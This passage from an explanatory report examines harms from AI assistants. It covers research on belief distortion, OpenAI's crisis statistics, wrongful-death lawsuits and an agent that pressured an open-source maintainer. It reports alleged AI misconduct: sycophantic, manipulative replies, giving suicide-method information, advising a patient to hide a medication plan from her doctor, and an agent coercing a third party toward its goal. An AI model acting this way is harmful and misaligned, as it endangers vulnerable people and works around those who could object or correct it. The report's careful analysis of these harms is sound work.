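Researchers also can't see most of what happens after a conversation. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of it, such as a user returning to say that they had sent the message and regretted it. They found signs of actually distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and of actually distorted actions in 0.018%. That is about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in fifty of those with the same potential to distort actions. The researchers think the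 true rates are probably higher because most people have no reason to report back. That seems likely, though some of the signs may be false alarms, since a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may just be polite.

The study is weakest on long exposure because it treats each conversation separately. If someone had a mildly flattering conversation every day for a year, those conversations would appear as a series of mild cases.

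The severity ratings are also uncertain. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A rater that always answered "mild" would pass it for everything except the severe cases, which matter most. The rater and the model it rated were also both Claude, so the rater may have missed faults they share. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

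### From a small share to a number of people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of crisis or emotional reliance in a given week. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at about that time. Multiplying the share by the number of weekly users gives the last column.

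| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the column could count some people more than once. The total could range from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, to almost 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

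These figures count people exposed, meaning those who may be vulnerable and who talk to ChatGPT, not people harmed. Many of them would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and some may have got help because it gave them a crisis line number. Estimating harm would require knowing how many received a bad answer, and how many of those did something they wouldn't otherwise have done.

OpenAI's post doesn't give either number. The company says that an update to GPT-5 made unsatisfactory answers 65% to 80% less common in these areas, but gives no rate for ordinary use before or after the update. On a test of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often people in crisis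 get a bad answer. The standard is also debatable, since the clinicians who judged the answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

The counts of people may also be too high. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can make up much of the count. If one user in 1,000 shows a sign, a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others produces about as many false alarms as there are real cases. OpenAI says its estimates could change materially as its methods improve.

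In a later post, OpenAI says that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a "difficult, long-term challenge", because the signals can be subtle and spread over many messages. The company that runs the assistant, like outside researchers, therefore has difficulty detecting long exposure.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Statistics can't show how an assistant affected a particular person. Courts may have to decide that, but so far the public record is mostly allegations.

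Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and pulled him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (complaint quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also say that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist", and that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations with technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

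OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company says that Raine broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm, and it cites a clause telling them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of information. It says he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11 and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. It also argues that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act".

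If OpenAI is right about Raine's history, it is harder to argue that ChatGPT caused his distress. But that history wouldn't rule out the claim that ChatGPT made things worse, and it would have made him more vulnerable. The terms of service are a weak safeguard because a teenager in crisis is among the people least likely to follow them. The chat logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's account against the full conversations.

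### Later lawsuits and where they stand

In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers claimed that the company released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (Fortune, 2025).

A lawsuit from October 2026 concerns a decision that nobody could reverse. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o made a plan for her to come off her seizure medicine in about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If that is true, the assistant helped keep the plan from the person most likely to object to it. OpenAI called the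 case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since withdrawn. The company had not yet responded in court when the article was published.

Another suit from the same month suggests that vulnerability can be hard to see in advance. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His parents say he had no history of mental illness, and that over three months ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy to nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's claim that police investigators named long exposure to these discussions as a contributing factor. This would be important evidence, but the report attributes it only to the family, and a police view isn't a court's finding.

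The courts have so far dealt with procedure. In February 2026, a San Francisco court ordered the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI, including Raine, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the request for coordination were about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Most of those who died were adults, so safeguards for teenagers wouldn't have protected them.

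In April 2026, a federal judge allowed the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg to continue a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that OpenAI wanted the case dismissed because of a separate state-court suit over the same deaths. The judge's rejection of that argument is not evidence for or against the allegations.

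The number of suits keeps growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states announced their own cases against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of the claims resemble those Meta had recently settled. More suits don't make any one allegation more likely to be true, and because few families sue, the number of suits is a poor measure of how common the harm is. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) still treats whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible as an open question.

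### When an agent puts pressure on someone else

An assistant can also pressure people other than its user. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a case in which an agent, in pursuit of a goal, pressured the maintainer of an open-source project. A maintainer looks after freely shared software and decides which changes to accept, so pressuring that person could help an agent get a change accepted.

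Someone in this position may never have chosen to deal with an assistant, and can't change its instructions or switch it off. Studies of users' conversations could easily miss such cases, because the pressure may arrive as a public comment or an email. Security scores could miss them too, since the maintainer might give in or abandon the project without losing any data.
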